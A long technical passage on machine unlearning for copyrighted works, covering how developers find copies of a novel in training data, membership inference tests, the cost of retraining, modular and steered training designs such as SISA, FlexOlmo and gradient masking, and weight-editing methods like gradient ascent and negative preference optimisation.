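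Many datasets are harder to search because, as Bogen and colleagues note, training examples tend not to be organised by source. Cleaning can also strip out the author's name, so a company may hold the full text of *Sandman Slim* but be unable to look it up under "Kadrey". It then has to search for the book's text, using a copy that Kadrey supplies.

### Exact matches

The quickest search compares files by their hashes. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and identical files always produce the same string. This search almost never flags a different file by mistake, but it misses any copy that differs by even one character, such as a later edition or a scan with one misread letter.

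Searching for passages from the work finds more. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes an index for exact text search at internet scale and uses it to look for test questions in training data. Some questions turned up because blogs and papers had quoted them as examples, and some matches were false positives. For a novel, the same search would find pirated copies and readers' favourite quotations. It would also find other documents containing text that the novel borrowed, such as an epigraph from Milton or the standard copyright notice.

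Developers have not agreed on how long a match must be to count. OpenAI and Meta both checked their training data for test questions, but OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4, while Meta looked for shared runs of 8 tokens for Llama 3. Shi and colleagues looked for runs of 13 tokens and treated a text as absent from the training data if fewer than 20% of its runs appeared there. On average, about 5% of the runs in those texts still appeared in the data, so a single 13-token match is weak evidence of copying.

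### Near-duplicates

Developers commonly look for edited copies with a method named MinHash, which Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, trace through the preparation of GPT-3, Pythia and other models. The software breaks each document into overlapping runs of, say, five tokens, and estimates how much two documents have in common:

J(A, B) = (runs found in both A and B) ÷ (runs found in A, in B or in both)

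J is the Jaccard similarity, which is 1 if the two sets of runs are identical and 0 if they share nothing. Comparing the full sets for every pair of documents would take too long, so the software applies a hash function to each of a document's runs and keeps only the smallest result. The chance that two documents have the same smallest result equals J. Repeating this with a hundred different hash functions gives a hundred numbers per document, and the fraction that match between two documents is a fair estimate of J.

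Suppose two editions of a novel have 100,000 distinct runs each and share 90,000 of them. J is 90,000 ÷ 110,000, or about 0.82, so a search with a threshold of 0.8 would probably catch the pair. The search would miss a website that posts one chapter word for word, because the chapter has only 5,000 of the novel's runs and J is 0.05. It would also miss a copy of the whole book with every tenth token changed, because half of the five-token runs no longer match and J falls to about 0.33. The search can also wrongly group short pages that share little more than a template or a licence notice.

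Models still learn from the copies that a search misses. In *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye further trained four small language models on data containing artificial 100-token passages and altered copies of them. A copy with 10 tokens replaced added at least 60% as much to the model's memory of the original as an exact copy did. A copy with 50 tokens replaced added 13% to 19% as much. The researchers then examined SlimPajama, a dataset whose developers had already removed near-duplicate documents. On average, a passage with 1,000 exact copies in SlimPajama had about 3,000 more copies with a tenth of the tokens edited. Few pages of an ordinary novel are repeated that often, but famous lines may be.

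Embeddings can find copies that share fewer words with the original. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text or picture, such that items with similar content get similar lists. Comparing these lists finds paraphrases, but also works that merely resemble each other. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) used embeddings to look for copies of logic puzzles in the training data of Olmo 3. The search found many exact copies and a few reworded ones, but most of the other close matches were easier puzzles of the same type. A search for *Sandman Slim* could likewise return other novels about foul-mouthed magicians in Los Angeles. Embedding a large dataset is also expensive, and the researchers embedded only a 1% sample of the pretraining data.

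*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) searches for word sequences but allows inexact matches. It lists 36 test questions that only this softer search flagged in training data, and gives the results of checking each by hand. A developer would need to do the same manual check before deleting anything.

### Copies inside other works

In *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (2024), the composer Ed Newton-Rex lists places where a work can turn up without its owner's knowledge. A photograph may appear in an advertisement, a song in an online video, and a newspaper article in a screenshot on social media. Finding each kind of copy requires a different search.

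Finding a page of a novel in a screenshot requires software that reads text in images, and its errors can cause an exact search to miss the page. A translation shares almost no tokens with the original. Multilingual embeddings may find it, but they may also return unrelated books on the same subject. Searching for characters' names can find summaries and fan fiction, but not reliably. The hero of *Sandman Slim* is James Stark, so a search for "Stark" would also return text about Iron Man and much of *Game of Thrones*, and it would miss any summary that refers to him only as "the narrator".

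Even after a perfect search, the developer must decide what belongs in the forget set. If a review quotes two paragraphs of the novel, the developer could delete just the quotation or the whole page, which is mostly the reviewer's work. Bogen and colleagues point out that derivative works may influence what a model produces even when there are reasonable arguments that they are fair use. Newton-Rex adds a less visible source of influence, synthetic data, which is text or other material that an older model generated. If the older model was trained on the novel, some of the novel's influence may pass to the new model through files that contain none of the novel's sentences.

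Finding every copy of a song can take several kinds of search. Suppose a developer's data contains the original recording, a web page with the lyrics, another singer's cover version and a film clip in which the recording plays. The developer can use an audio fingerprint, a compact record of a recording's sound patterns, to recognise the same recording after compression or trimming.

| Form of the song | Search that could find it | Likely misses | Likely wrong catches |
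|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | File hash, then audio fingerprint | Heavily altered versions | Other songs that sample the recording |
| Lyrics page | Exact and near-duplicate text search | Translated or misheard lyrics | Pages that quote one line |
| Cover version | Comparison of melody, or a transcript of the words | Loose instrumental arrangements | Songs with a similar tune |
| Film clip | Audio fingerprint of the soundtrack | Music hidden under loud dialogue | The film's own dialogue and pictures |

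The right search also depends on who requests the removal. A record label that owns only the recording has no claim on the cover, but a songwriter who owns the words and tune may want all four forms removed. The film clip contains other people's work, so the developer might mute the song instead of deleting the clip.

Newton-Rex is right that matching the original recording alone will not find every use of a song. He also writes that automatic recognition would miss the composition in a sound recording, the lyrics in a song and the dialogue in a film. That claim is too strong if the developer also transcribes the audio and searches the transcript. He was arguing against opt-out schemes and gives no error rates.

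### Deleting the matches and training again

In the retraining experiment described above, new models still completed about 40% of the 50-token sequences that Liu and colleagues had deleted from the training data. The researchers had trained the original models, in four sizes, on the same 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. To find the sequences, they gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and took the most probable token at each step. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model's next 25 tokens matched the document exactly, which gave 76,648 sequences for the smallest model and 175,813 for the largest.

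For each size, they then filtered the data at four strengths and trained a new model on each filtered version. The weakest filter deleted a 50-token stretch only if it matched a listed sequence in full. The others deleted any stretch that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with a listed sequence.

The weakest filter, which produced the 40% figure, removed only about 0.05% of the training tokens. The 20-token and 10-token filters removed about 0.6% and 1.6% of the tokens and left fewer completions. With the 5-token filter, the model could still complete only about 1% of the sequences, but the filter removed about 31% of the training data.

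The researchers searched the original data for a few randomly chosen surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. Many of the sequences that survived the weakest filter came from templates, such as genealogy pages that differ only in the surname. They found no sign that a model had reinvented an original piece of writing, but they tested only the openings of documents, where templates are common.

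A further experiment showed that someone can evade such a filter on purpose. The researchers took short texts too recent for the models to have seen, including a *New York Times* excerpt and a social media post, and made up to 2,000 altered versions of each. They then fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen models of 0.5 to 9 billion weights on these versions. For the social media post, even the smallest model learned to reproduce the original exactly from versions in which half the tokens were random. No version contained a long run of the original, so an overlap search would have missed them all.

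A forget set defined by overlap therefore depends heavily on the minimum match length. A long minimum misses edited copies from which a model can piece the text together, while a short one deletes unrelated writing. A filter for one novel would have fewer runs of words to match, so it would discard far less than 31% of the data, but a run such as "at the end of the" would still occur throughout the dataset. Liu and colleagues suggest treating a group of similar sequences as one unit of data. For a novel, the forget set would then be the book and its near-copies, with a person deciding the doubtful cases.

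### When nobody can search the data

An author outside the company, or a developer that has lost its records, can try membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training data. Training lowers a model's loss on the texts it is trained on, but a low loss alone is weak evidence, because some texts, such as tax forms, are easy to predict even if the model was never trained on them. The tester therefore compares the model's loss on the disputed work with its loss on similar works that were not in the training data, or with other models' loss on the same work.

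One of the strongest methods, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), uses many comparison models. The tester trains some with the disputed text and some without it, and records the loss of each on that text. This gives two ranges of typical values. If ℓ is the loss of the model under investigation, the test computes:

score = (probability of ℓ if the text was in training) ÷ (probability of ℓ if it was not)

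A score well above 1 suggests that the model was trained on the text. Researchers often summarise such a test by its AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives an AUC of 1.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 comparison models to test how well the method works on language models. With a typical amount of data and one pass through it, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model size, from 10 million to 1 billion weights. When they trained a small model with two passes through half the data instead of one pass through all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that larger datasets and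 fewer passes weaken the trace of each text.

Tests that need less computation do no better on average. Shi and colleagues tried 18 of them on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights, and the best had an average AUC of 0.68. When the training texts and the unseen texts were of different kinds, the AUC of some tests shifted by as much as 0.42. An author who compares a novel with newspaper articles may therefore be measuring the difference between fiction and journalism rather than whether the model was trained on the novel.

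Banaei and colleagues tested the method under close to ideal conditions. They matched documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the training of OLMo 2 1B. The reference model was the official model, trained in the same order without the inserted documents. For new documents inserted once, training raised the probability of each correct token by about 2% on average. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85% of pairs, and the AUC was 0.767.

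This test is still too weak for a single document. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. A refined score raised this to 8.8%, and separate thresholds for each type of document raised it to 31.4%, mainly because short, formulaic posts are easier to detect. Suppose 500 of 10,000 novels were in the training data. At the 3.8% detection rate, the test would flag 19 of those 500 and 95 of the other 9,500, so most of the flagged novels would not have been in the training data.

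A work is easier to detect when the training data contains several copies of it. For scientific papers inserted eight times, the test detected 79% at the same false alarm rate, although this figure is based on only about 100 pairs. A bestseller with many copies in the data may therefore be detectable when an obscure novel is not. Long passages recited by the model are usually better evidence than a loss score. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how well membership inference worked on it.

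A positive result from a membership inference test may come from a near-copy of the work. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-weight model on news articles and set their test to wrongly flag 1% of absent articles that had no near-copies in the data. The test flagged 99.7% of absent articles that did have a near-copy in the data. An author who objects to training on any version of the work may not mind this error. But the test doesn't identify which file to delete, so a developer still has to search the data.

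### Pooling an author's works

Membership inference works much better on a collection than on one document. Training raises the scores of most works slightly, and averaging over many works cancels much of the random variation between them. When Banaei and colleagues compared the average score of 10 inserted documents with that of 10 unseen ones, the AUC rose from 0.767 to 0.949, and with 20 it reached 0.990. In their paired test, 13 pairs were enough to detect training 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

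An author with twenty published stories is therefore in a better position than one with a single novel, but still needs comparable writing the model hasn't seen, such as unpublished stories from the same years. The number of pairs needed also depends on the comparison model. It rose from 13 to 87 when the researchers used only the published checkpoint from before the training stage. A new model trained on the same data in a different order did almost as well as the ideal reference, but an outsider would rarely have that data.

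Pooling does not correct a bad comparison. Training on some scientific papers also improved the model's predictions on unseen papers, and this improvement was larger than the extra gain from training on a particular paper. When the researchers compared 13 unseen papers with unseen posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. The test could make the same error with an author's stories if the model had trained on many similar stories by other people.

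## Retraining without the work

Once a developer has a list of files to remove, the most dependable way to eliminate their influence on a model is to delete them from the dataset, reset the weights to random values and train again. The developer doesn't need to know which weights the novel affected. No batch in the new run contains a deleted file, so those files can't affect any training step. The result is a reference model, and in the formal definition ε and δ are both 0.

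Bogen and colleagues note that researchers often call retraining the "gold standard" of unlearning. They keep the quotation marks because retraining removes only the data listed for removal. Copies of the novel that the search missed remain in the new training data, as does any synthetic data the old model generated.

The old model may also have graded web pages so that the company could keep only those with high scores, in which case the novel had some influence on which pages stayed. One novel's effect on synthetic text or on such choices is probably tiny. Still, a company that wanted to remove every trace would have to replace the synthetic text and grade the pages again with a clean model. (Some researchers deliberately train a new model on the outputs of an unlearned one, a cheaper technique that belongs with the methods for changing trained weights.)

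The company also has to withdraw the old model, and if it published the weights, it cannot recall other people's copies.

### What one run costs

A common rule of thumb for the computation in a training run is:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make the prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out the gradients. For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, this comes to 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

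Developers run this calculation on GPUs, chips that do many operations in parallel. If each GPU performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run takes about 4.4 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs about $9 million, not counting fine-tuning, testing, staff and any failed runs. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million at the same rates.

The assumed speed is a little optimistic compared with a run whose details are published. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens, using 512 Nvidia H100 GPUs for three days. That is about 37,000 GPU-hours, or $74,000 at $2 an hour. By the rule of thumb, each GPU averaged about 3.2 × 10^14 operations a second. At that speed, the larger model would need 5.5 million GPU-hours and cost about $11 million.

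A novel of 130,000 tokens is about one part in 115 million of the larger model's training data. Its share of the original computation was a little over two minutes on one GPU, worth about 8 cents. To retrain the model without the novel, the developer has to repeat all the rest of that computation.

The developer may be able to repeat only part of the training run. Achille, Kearns and colleagues point out in *AI model disgorgement* (2024) that training can restart from the last checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, from before the model first saw the unwanted data. This helps if the data came late, but developers usually shuffle the training text. The novel fills about 32 blocks of 4,096 tokens. If these are scattered at random through one pass over the data, the first appears on average only 3% of the way in, and the developer would have to repeat the other 97%. It could repeat much less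 by waiting until near the end of training to use works whose owners seem likely to object, but it would have to identify those works in advance.

Achille and colleagues, who all worked at Amazon, raise another objection besides cost. A retrained model can behave quite differently from the old one, even when trained on the same data, because training is partly random. Businesses build other software around a model's behavior, and frequent retraining would keep breaking that software. This is a good reason not to retrain for every request, but a weaker reason not to retrain once or twice a year, since developers replace their models anyway.

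### One run for many requests

A developer can collect requests and retrain once without any of the works. Separate runs for 10,000 authors, at $9 million each, would cost about $90 billion in total. A single run that leaves out all their works would cost about $900 per author. If the developer was going to train a new model anyway, the extra cost is mainly that of finding and deleting the files.

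Ben Brooks told the Senate that Stability AI was doing essentially this. Each author has to wait for the next model, and people keep using the old one until then. Bogen and colleagues mention that batching requests could reduce the number of runs, but they expect that a company might still have to retrain the same model many times because requests keep arriving.

Expense is a strong objection to retraining a model immediately to remove one author's book, but a weak objection if the company waits and leaves the book out of a training run it has already planned.

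### Splitting the data in advance

Much of the research on exact unlearning tries to reduce how much of the training a developer must repeat. The best-known early design is SISA, which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, named after its four elements: sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. It works as follows:

1. The developer divides the training data at random into equal parts called shards. Each item goes into only one shard.
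2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The models share no gradients, so an item can affect only the model for its own shard.
3. Within each shard, it divides the data into slices. It trains first on slice one, then on slices one and two together, and so on, saving the weights before it adds each slice.
4. When someone uses the system, all the models answer and the software combines their answers, for example by majority vote.

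To remove an item, the developer deletes it from its slice, restores the weights saved before that slice was added, and retrains that model from there. The other models stay the same.

With 20 shards, a single request affects only a twentieth of the data. Slicing saves much less, at most a third of the remaining work on average. Each round of training repeats all the earlier slices, so the later rounds take longest, and most removals require redoing them.

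Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA on classifiers, which sort items into categories, with 20 shards of 50 slices each.

| Task | Removal requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying shopping records | 8 | 4.63× | Under 2 |
| Reading house numbers in photographs | 18 | 2.45× | Under 2 |
| Recognising 1,000 kinds of object | 39 | 1.36× | 19.45 |

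The object-recognition result is the most worrying for applying SISA to generative models. The task was harder, and each model had too few examples of each kind of object to learn it well. In a related test, the researchers recovered much of the lost accuracy by starting every model from weights already trained on a public set of pictures. With ten shards, this reduced the drop in accuracy to about 4 percentage points, or under 1 when the right label only had to be among the top five guesses. But SISA cannot remove the influence of the pictures used to train those starting weights.

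The speed-up also shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. Suppose there are S shards, and K requests arrive that each concern a random item. A given shard escapes one request with probability 1 − 1/S, and escapes all K with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore:

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

With 20 shards, one request affects 5% of the data, ten affect about 40%, and a hundred affect more than 99%. This fits the researchers' finding that the benefit disappears once there are about three times as many requests as shards. A request to remove a single novel can cause the same problem if the dataset contains ten copies, since they may be in eight different shards.

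Bourtoule and colleagues reply that requests are rare in practice, at about one for every million items in the dataset. However, the formula depends on the number of requests per shard, not on the size of the dataset. At that rate, a dataset of a billion documents would receive a thousand requests, which would almost certainly reach all 20 shards.

Using more shards reduces retraining but gives each model less data to learn from. With 1,000 shards, a hundred requests would affect about 9.5% of the data, but each model would learn from only 15 billion tokens of the 15-trillion-token dataset. The developer can also put works whose owners are likely to object into a few small, separate shards. An AI company might do this with books by authors who have already sued it, though it can't predict every later request.

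*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains that the exact guarantee also requires people to choose their requests without reference to the trained models. But authors often ask for removal because they have seen a chatbot recite their work. What the chatbot recites depends partly on how the software happened to divide the data, so the requests, and the data that remain, are no longer independent of that division. The paper restores a guarantee by drawing the shards independently of one another.

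SISA is also awkward for a chatbot because software would have to combine the predictions of 20 models for every token, which takes more computing and storage than running one model of the same size. Achille and colleagues list slower answers and lower accuracy among the drawbacks of splitting data more finely. They add that a developer can delete the affected model from the group instead of retraining it, but would lose everything else that model learned.

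### Language models with removable parts

FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), applies the same idea to a large language model without running several complete models side by side. It is a mixture of experts, a model in which each layer has several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router that chooses which of them process each token.

Ordinarily a developer trains the experts and the router together on all the data, so every expert depends on every work. In FlexOlmo, the developer first trains a model on public data. Each owner of further data then copies this model, freezes its weights, and adds one new expert, which trains only on that owner's data. Because each expert learns to work alongside the same frozen model, the developer can later join them together. The router has a separate row of numbers for each expert, so the developer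 can leave out an owner's data by deleting the expert and its row, with no further training.

The full version has one public expert and seven others, for data such as news, computer code and creative writing. It has 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion are active for any one token. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, while its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

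Separate training lowers quality somewhat. In a smaller comparison with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 51.5, but used twice as much computation. When limited to the same computation as FlexOlmo, and so to half the data, it scored 46.3.

The removal is also strictest in a slightly weaker version of the model. The researchers got the best scores by tuning the whole router after joining the experts, which lets one expert influence the rows that belong to others. Without that step, the average score was 51.3, about one point lower.

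For a novelist, the main limitation is that the smallest removable part is a whole expert. If *Sandman Slim* were in the creative writing data, the developer could delete the expert trained on that data, but would lose what it had learned from every other story. The developer could instead retrain the expert without the novel, on 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the amount used for the public model. This would take far less computation than full retraining, but still a great deal for one book. Neither option would remove the influence of any copy in the public data. The researchers used an automatic classifier to remove news and creative writing from the public web data, but such a classifier is likely to miss some pages.

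### Keeping the text outside the weights

Another approach is never to train on the disputed works. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, trained models with 1.3 billion weights on text that was out of copyright or permissively licensed. They put riskier text, such as copyrighted books and news, in a separate datastore, a searchable collection that the model uses only when generating text.

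In the version that worked best, the datastore records which token came next after each stretch of text. The software finds stored passages that resemble the current one and mixes their next tokens with the model's own prediction:

p = λ × p_store + (1 − λ) × p_model

Here p is the final probability of a token, p_store is the share of the similar passages that continue with it, p_model is its probability from the weights, and λ (lambda) sets how much the datastore counts. Suppose the next word in a sentence about the hero of *Sandman Slim* is his surname. The model alone gives "Stark" a probability of 1%, 60% of the similar passages continue with it, and λ is 0.3. The final probability is then about 19%. If Kadrey asks for removal, the developer deletes his book's entries, and they immediately stop affecting the output. The weights need no change because the model was never trained on the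 book.

The researchers compared SILO in 14 subject areas with Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on higher-risk text. Without the datastore, SILO did much worse than Pythia in areas its licensed data did not cover. Adding the datastore closed 90% of the gap on average.

Licensed text includes little modern fiction. The collection that Min and colleagues assembled had 228 billion tokens, but only 2.9 billion came from books, all of them out of copyright. The Pile had 47.1 billion tokens from books. A model trained on the licensed collection therefore depends heavily on its datastore for modern fiction. The datastore holds the full text of each novel, and the system can draw on it until the developer deletes it. Min and colleagues accept that their design does not eliminate the legal risk. It makes opting out easy, but it doesn't settle whether the developer may use a book before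 removing it.

### Steering a work into chosen weights

Gradient routing trains the model on all the data in one run but controls which weights learn from which text. The developer labels the data it may want to remove and sets aside some weights for that data. Later, the developer can set those weights to zero, much as it would delete an expert. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024) and tested it on language models with 28 million and 700 million weights.

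The larger test used only 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "vaccine", as labels to try to confine knowledge of viruses to a small part of the network. Deleting that part at first damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text even more than its predictions of virology text. After brief retraining on ordinary text to repair the damage, and an attempt to restore the virology knowledge with two examples, the loss on virology text was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text, so the method had separated the subject, but imperfectly.

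Researchers at Anthropic and its fellows programme developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, calculate the gradients as usual but change the update rule for labelled text:

w_new = w_old − η × m × gradient

The mask m is 1 for the removable weights and 0 for all others, so labelled text cannot directly change the general weights. For some text known to be harmless, the software switches off the removable weights, which trains the rest of the model to work without them. On the remaining text, training updates all the weights as usual.

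The main test removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. After the researchers deleted the removable weights, the model was worse at biology than a model trained without the biology articles, probably because articles on other subjects also contain some biology. Its general performance was only as good as that of an ordinary model with 5% to 6% less training. The removal was also hard to undo. The model needed 92 million tokens of further training on biology to return to a normal level in the subject, the same as a model trained with strict filtering. A model whose trained weights the researchers had altered to hide its biology needed 13 million.

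The method tolerates missed copies, which is its most useful property for copyright requests. In a smaller test, the researchers trained a model on English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the removable weights specialise in Spanish, they also respond most strongly to unlabelled Spanish, so they absorb most of what the model learns from it.

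This might not work for a single novel. The biology articles came to about 137 million tokens, as much as a thousand novels, and both biology and Spanish have a distinctive vocabulary, while an unlabelled copy of *Sandman Slim* looks much like other fantasy fiction. The result is also not exact unlearning. The removable weights contribute to the model's predictions when it trains on unlabelled text, so what they learned from the labelled works can indirectly affect how the general weights change.

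### From subjects to single texts

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tried to isolate the influence of individual texts. They first tested a simple form of gradient masking, in which repeated texts could change only one set of weights and other texts could change only the rest. The model became worse at language in general because the repeated texts no longer trained its general weights. Removing the weights reserved for repeated texts made it even worse, because the two sets had come to depend on each other during training.

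Their alternative gives each repeated text its own small group of artificial neurons, the units that the weights connect. These neurons are active only when the model trains on that text. The shared neurons also learn from the text, but training on other texts keeps disrupting what they have memorised word for word. The text's own neurons are protected from this disruption. The researchers tested the method on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights. An ordinary model's loss on the repeated texts was about 200 times lower than on similar unseen ones. Switching off the neurons assigned to the repeated texts closed more than half of this gap without harming general performance.

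This comes closest to what an author with one memorised book might want. It reduces the model's ability to recite the book but is designed to keep whatever the shared neurons learned from it about storytelling or style, so it would do little for an author who objects to the training itself.

The largest published test of steered training used models with up to 5 billion weights. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added four small removable modules to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One training run gave results close to those of five separate models, each trained on different data, while using a fifth of the computation.

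The modular method did better than ordinary filtering when labels were missing. With only half the data labelled, an ordinary model would need 60% of a normal training run to match the modular model's skill in the removed subjects, and 85% to match the filtered models' skill, so both kept a good deal. The modules are also not fully isolated, because about half the batches of specialist text in these experiments updated the shared weights too. The method therefore only approximates retraining, and an author would have to rely on tests of the resulting model.

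*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts within a mixture-of-experts model. Deleting those experts matched the strongest methods that alter trained weights only when followed by a light application of one of those methods.

Anthropic researchers helped develop both selective gradient masking and the modular models, but the papers report experiments, not the use of either technique in the company's Claude models. Roland and colleagues say they have not tested whether their results hold for the largest models or in a commercial product. They also warn that the added complexity may deter developers. Ai2 has published FlexOlmo's weights, but as a research model.

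All these designs must be in place before training begins. A developer that trained its model the ordinary way would have to pay for a complete new run to adopt one, and could leave the novel out of that run anyway.

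## Changing the trained weights to cancel the work

A developer that doesn't want to repeat a training run can instead change the weights of the model it already has. It can't correctly remove a text's influence just by recording how much the text changes the weights during training and subtracting that amount if the author later asks for removal, even if the model has only one weight.

Suppose the weight w starts at 0, the loss on a data item x is (w − x)²/2, and the step size is 0.5. The gradient is w − x, so each step moves the weight halfway towards the item. If the data are 4 and then 0, training moves the weight to 2 and then back to 1. Without the 4, the weight would have stayed at 0. The training log records that the 4 raised the weight by 2, but subtracting 2 from the final weight gives −1 instead of 0.

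The subtraction fails because the second step depended on the first: it started from 2 instead of 0 and halved the effect of the 4. In general, each later step multiplies the effect of a small earlier change by 1 − ηh, where η is the step size and h is the curvature, or how fast the gradient changes with the weight. In this example h is 1, so the multiplier is 0.5, and a developer could easily correct for it. But in a language model, the curvature involves billions of weights and changes from step to step, and a novel's effect passes through a very long series of steps.

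### Estimating the retrained weights

Influence functions skip the training history and estimate the retrained weights from the final ones. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this older statistical technique to modern machine learning. The estimate for a model trained without item z is:

θ_without z ≈ θ + (1/n) × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ(z)

Here θ is all the trained weights, n is the number of training items, and ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on item z at the trained weights. The Hessian, H, is a table of the loss's curvatures, averaged over the training data, with a row and a column for every weight. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a gradient into how far to move the weights. The same gradient moves a weight farther where the loss curves gently than where it curves sharply.

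At the lowest average loss, the gradients of all the items cancel out. Removing z upsets this balance and moves the lowest point. The formula estimates the new position by assuming that the loss near the old one is shaped like a parabola. Suppose the data are ninety-nine 0s and one 4, with the same loss as before. The best weight is the average, 0.04, and H is 1. The gradient for the 4 is 0.04 − 4 = −3.96, which is −0.0396 when divided by the 100 items. The estimate is therefore 0.04 − 0.0396 = 0.0004, and the correct answer is 0.

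This works well for simple models whose loss is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. One example is logistic regression (a basic method for sorting items into two classes) with a penalty on large weights. According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), the estimates for such models should agree closely with the results of actual retraining.

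Large neural networks don't meet the formula's assumptions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) points out that many different sets of weights can fit the data equally well, in which case H may have no inverse. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, so the gradients don't cancel out. For a model with 70 billion weights, H would also have about 5 × 10²¹ entries. Software can approximate the calculation without writing out all of H, but in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), the accuracy of the estimates fell sharply as the number of weights increased.

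The 2022 paper found that, for neural networks, the estimates closely match the result of a different procedure, which starts from the trained weights and changes the loss on z while penalising changes to the weights and to the model's other predictions. The estimates can still help a researcher study which texts influenced an answer, but they don't give the developer a model that never trained on the novel.

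### Raising the loss on the novel

Gradient ascent is much simpler. The developer runs the training software on the forget set with the sign of the update reversed:

w_new = w_old + η × gradient

Each step raises the loss on the novel, making the model less likely to continue the novel's sentences. The steps need little computation because the forget set is small. But they don't undo the original training, because their gradients are computed from the final weights, not from the weights the model had when it first trained on the novel.

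The loss also has no upper limit. It is about 13.8 when the model gives the correct token a probability of one in a million, and it keeps rising as the probability falls. Worse, the gradient gets larger as the text becomes less likely. Just before the network calculates its probabilities, it gives every token a score, and the gradient for the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. That size is 0.01 when p is 99% and 0.99 when p is 1%. Gradient ascent therefore starts slowly on a well-memorised passage and acts most strongly on text that the model has already stopped producing.

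In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on invented biographies of 200 authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. When they used gradient ascent to remove two authors, the model at the sixth step was closest to one retrained without them, and it quickly got worse after that. After enough steps it produced gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. The best step to stop at varied from case to case with no clear pattern. Zhang and colleagues could find it by comparing each version with a retrained model, which a company trying to avoid retraining would not have.

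The usual remedy is to train on other text at the same time. The developer minimises a combined loss:

L = λ × L_retain − L_forget

L_retain is the loss on a sample of the retain set, L_forget is the loss on the novel, and λ sets how much the retain set counts. If training against the novel also makes the model worse at ordinary dialogue, the loss on the other books in the sample counteracts that change. Xu and colleagues note that most methods of this kind minimise a version of this sum, often with a further penalty for moving far from the original weights.

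The two terms still work against each other, since most of what helps a network predict *Sandman Slim* also helps it predict other English prose. In *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between the gradients of the forget set and the retain set, and found that the two pointed partly in the same direction in every case they tried. The overlap was low when they removed a whole category of pictures and high when they removed a random tenth of the data. Removing a single novel among many is probably closer to removing a random tenth.

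Before taking the forgetting step, the method removes the part of the forget gradient that overlaps with the retain gradient. Suppose a model has two weights, the forget gradient is (3, 4), and the retain gradient is (0, 2). A step along (3, 4) would also raise the retain loss, because both gradients are positive for the second weight. The method therefore uses (3, 0), which is 60% as long and raises the loss on the novel without affecting the retain loss, at least for a very small step. A separate step then lowers the retain loss.

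### Weakening the push as the text becomes unlikely

Zhang and colleagues dealt with collapse by changing the forgetting term itself. They adapted a method for training chatbots on pairs of answers, in which a person has marked one answer as better. Their version, negative preference optimisation, has only the worse answer, which is the text to forget. The loss to minimise is the average over the forget set of:

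(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p_orig)^β)

Here p is the probability that the current model gives to a passage, p_orig is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β is a positive setting. The resulting update is the same as in gradient ascent, except that the software multiplies each passage's gradient by a weighting factor:

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p_orig^β)

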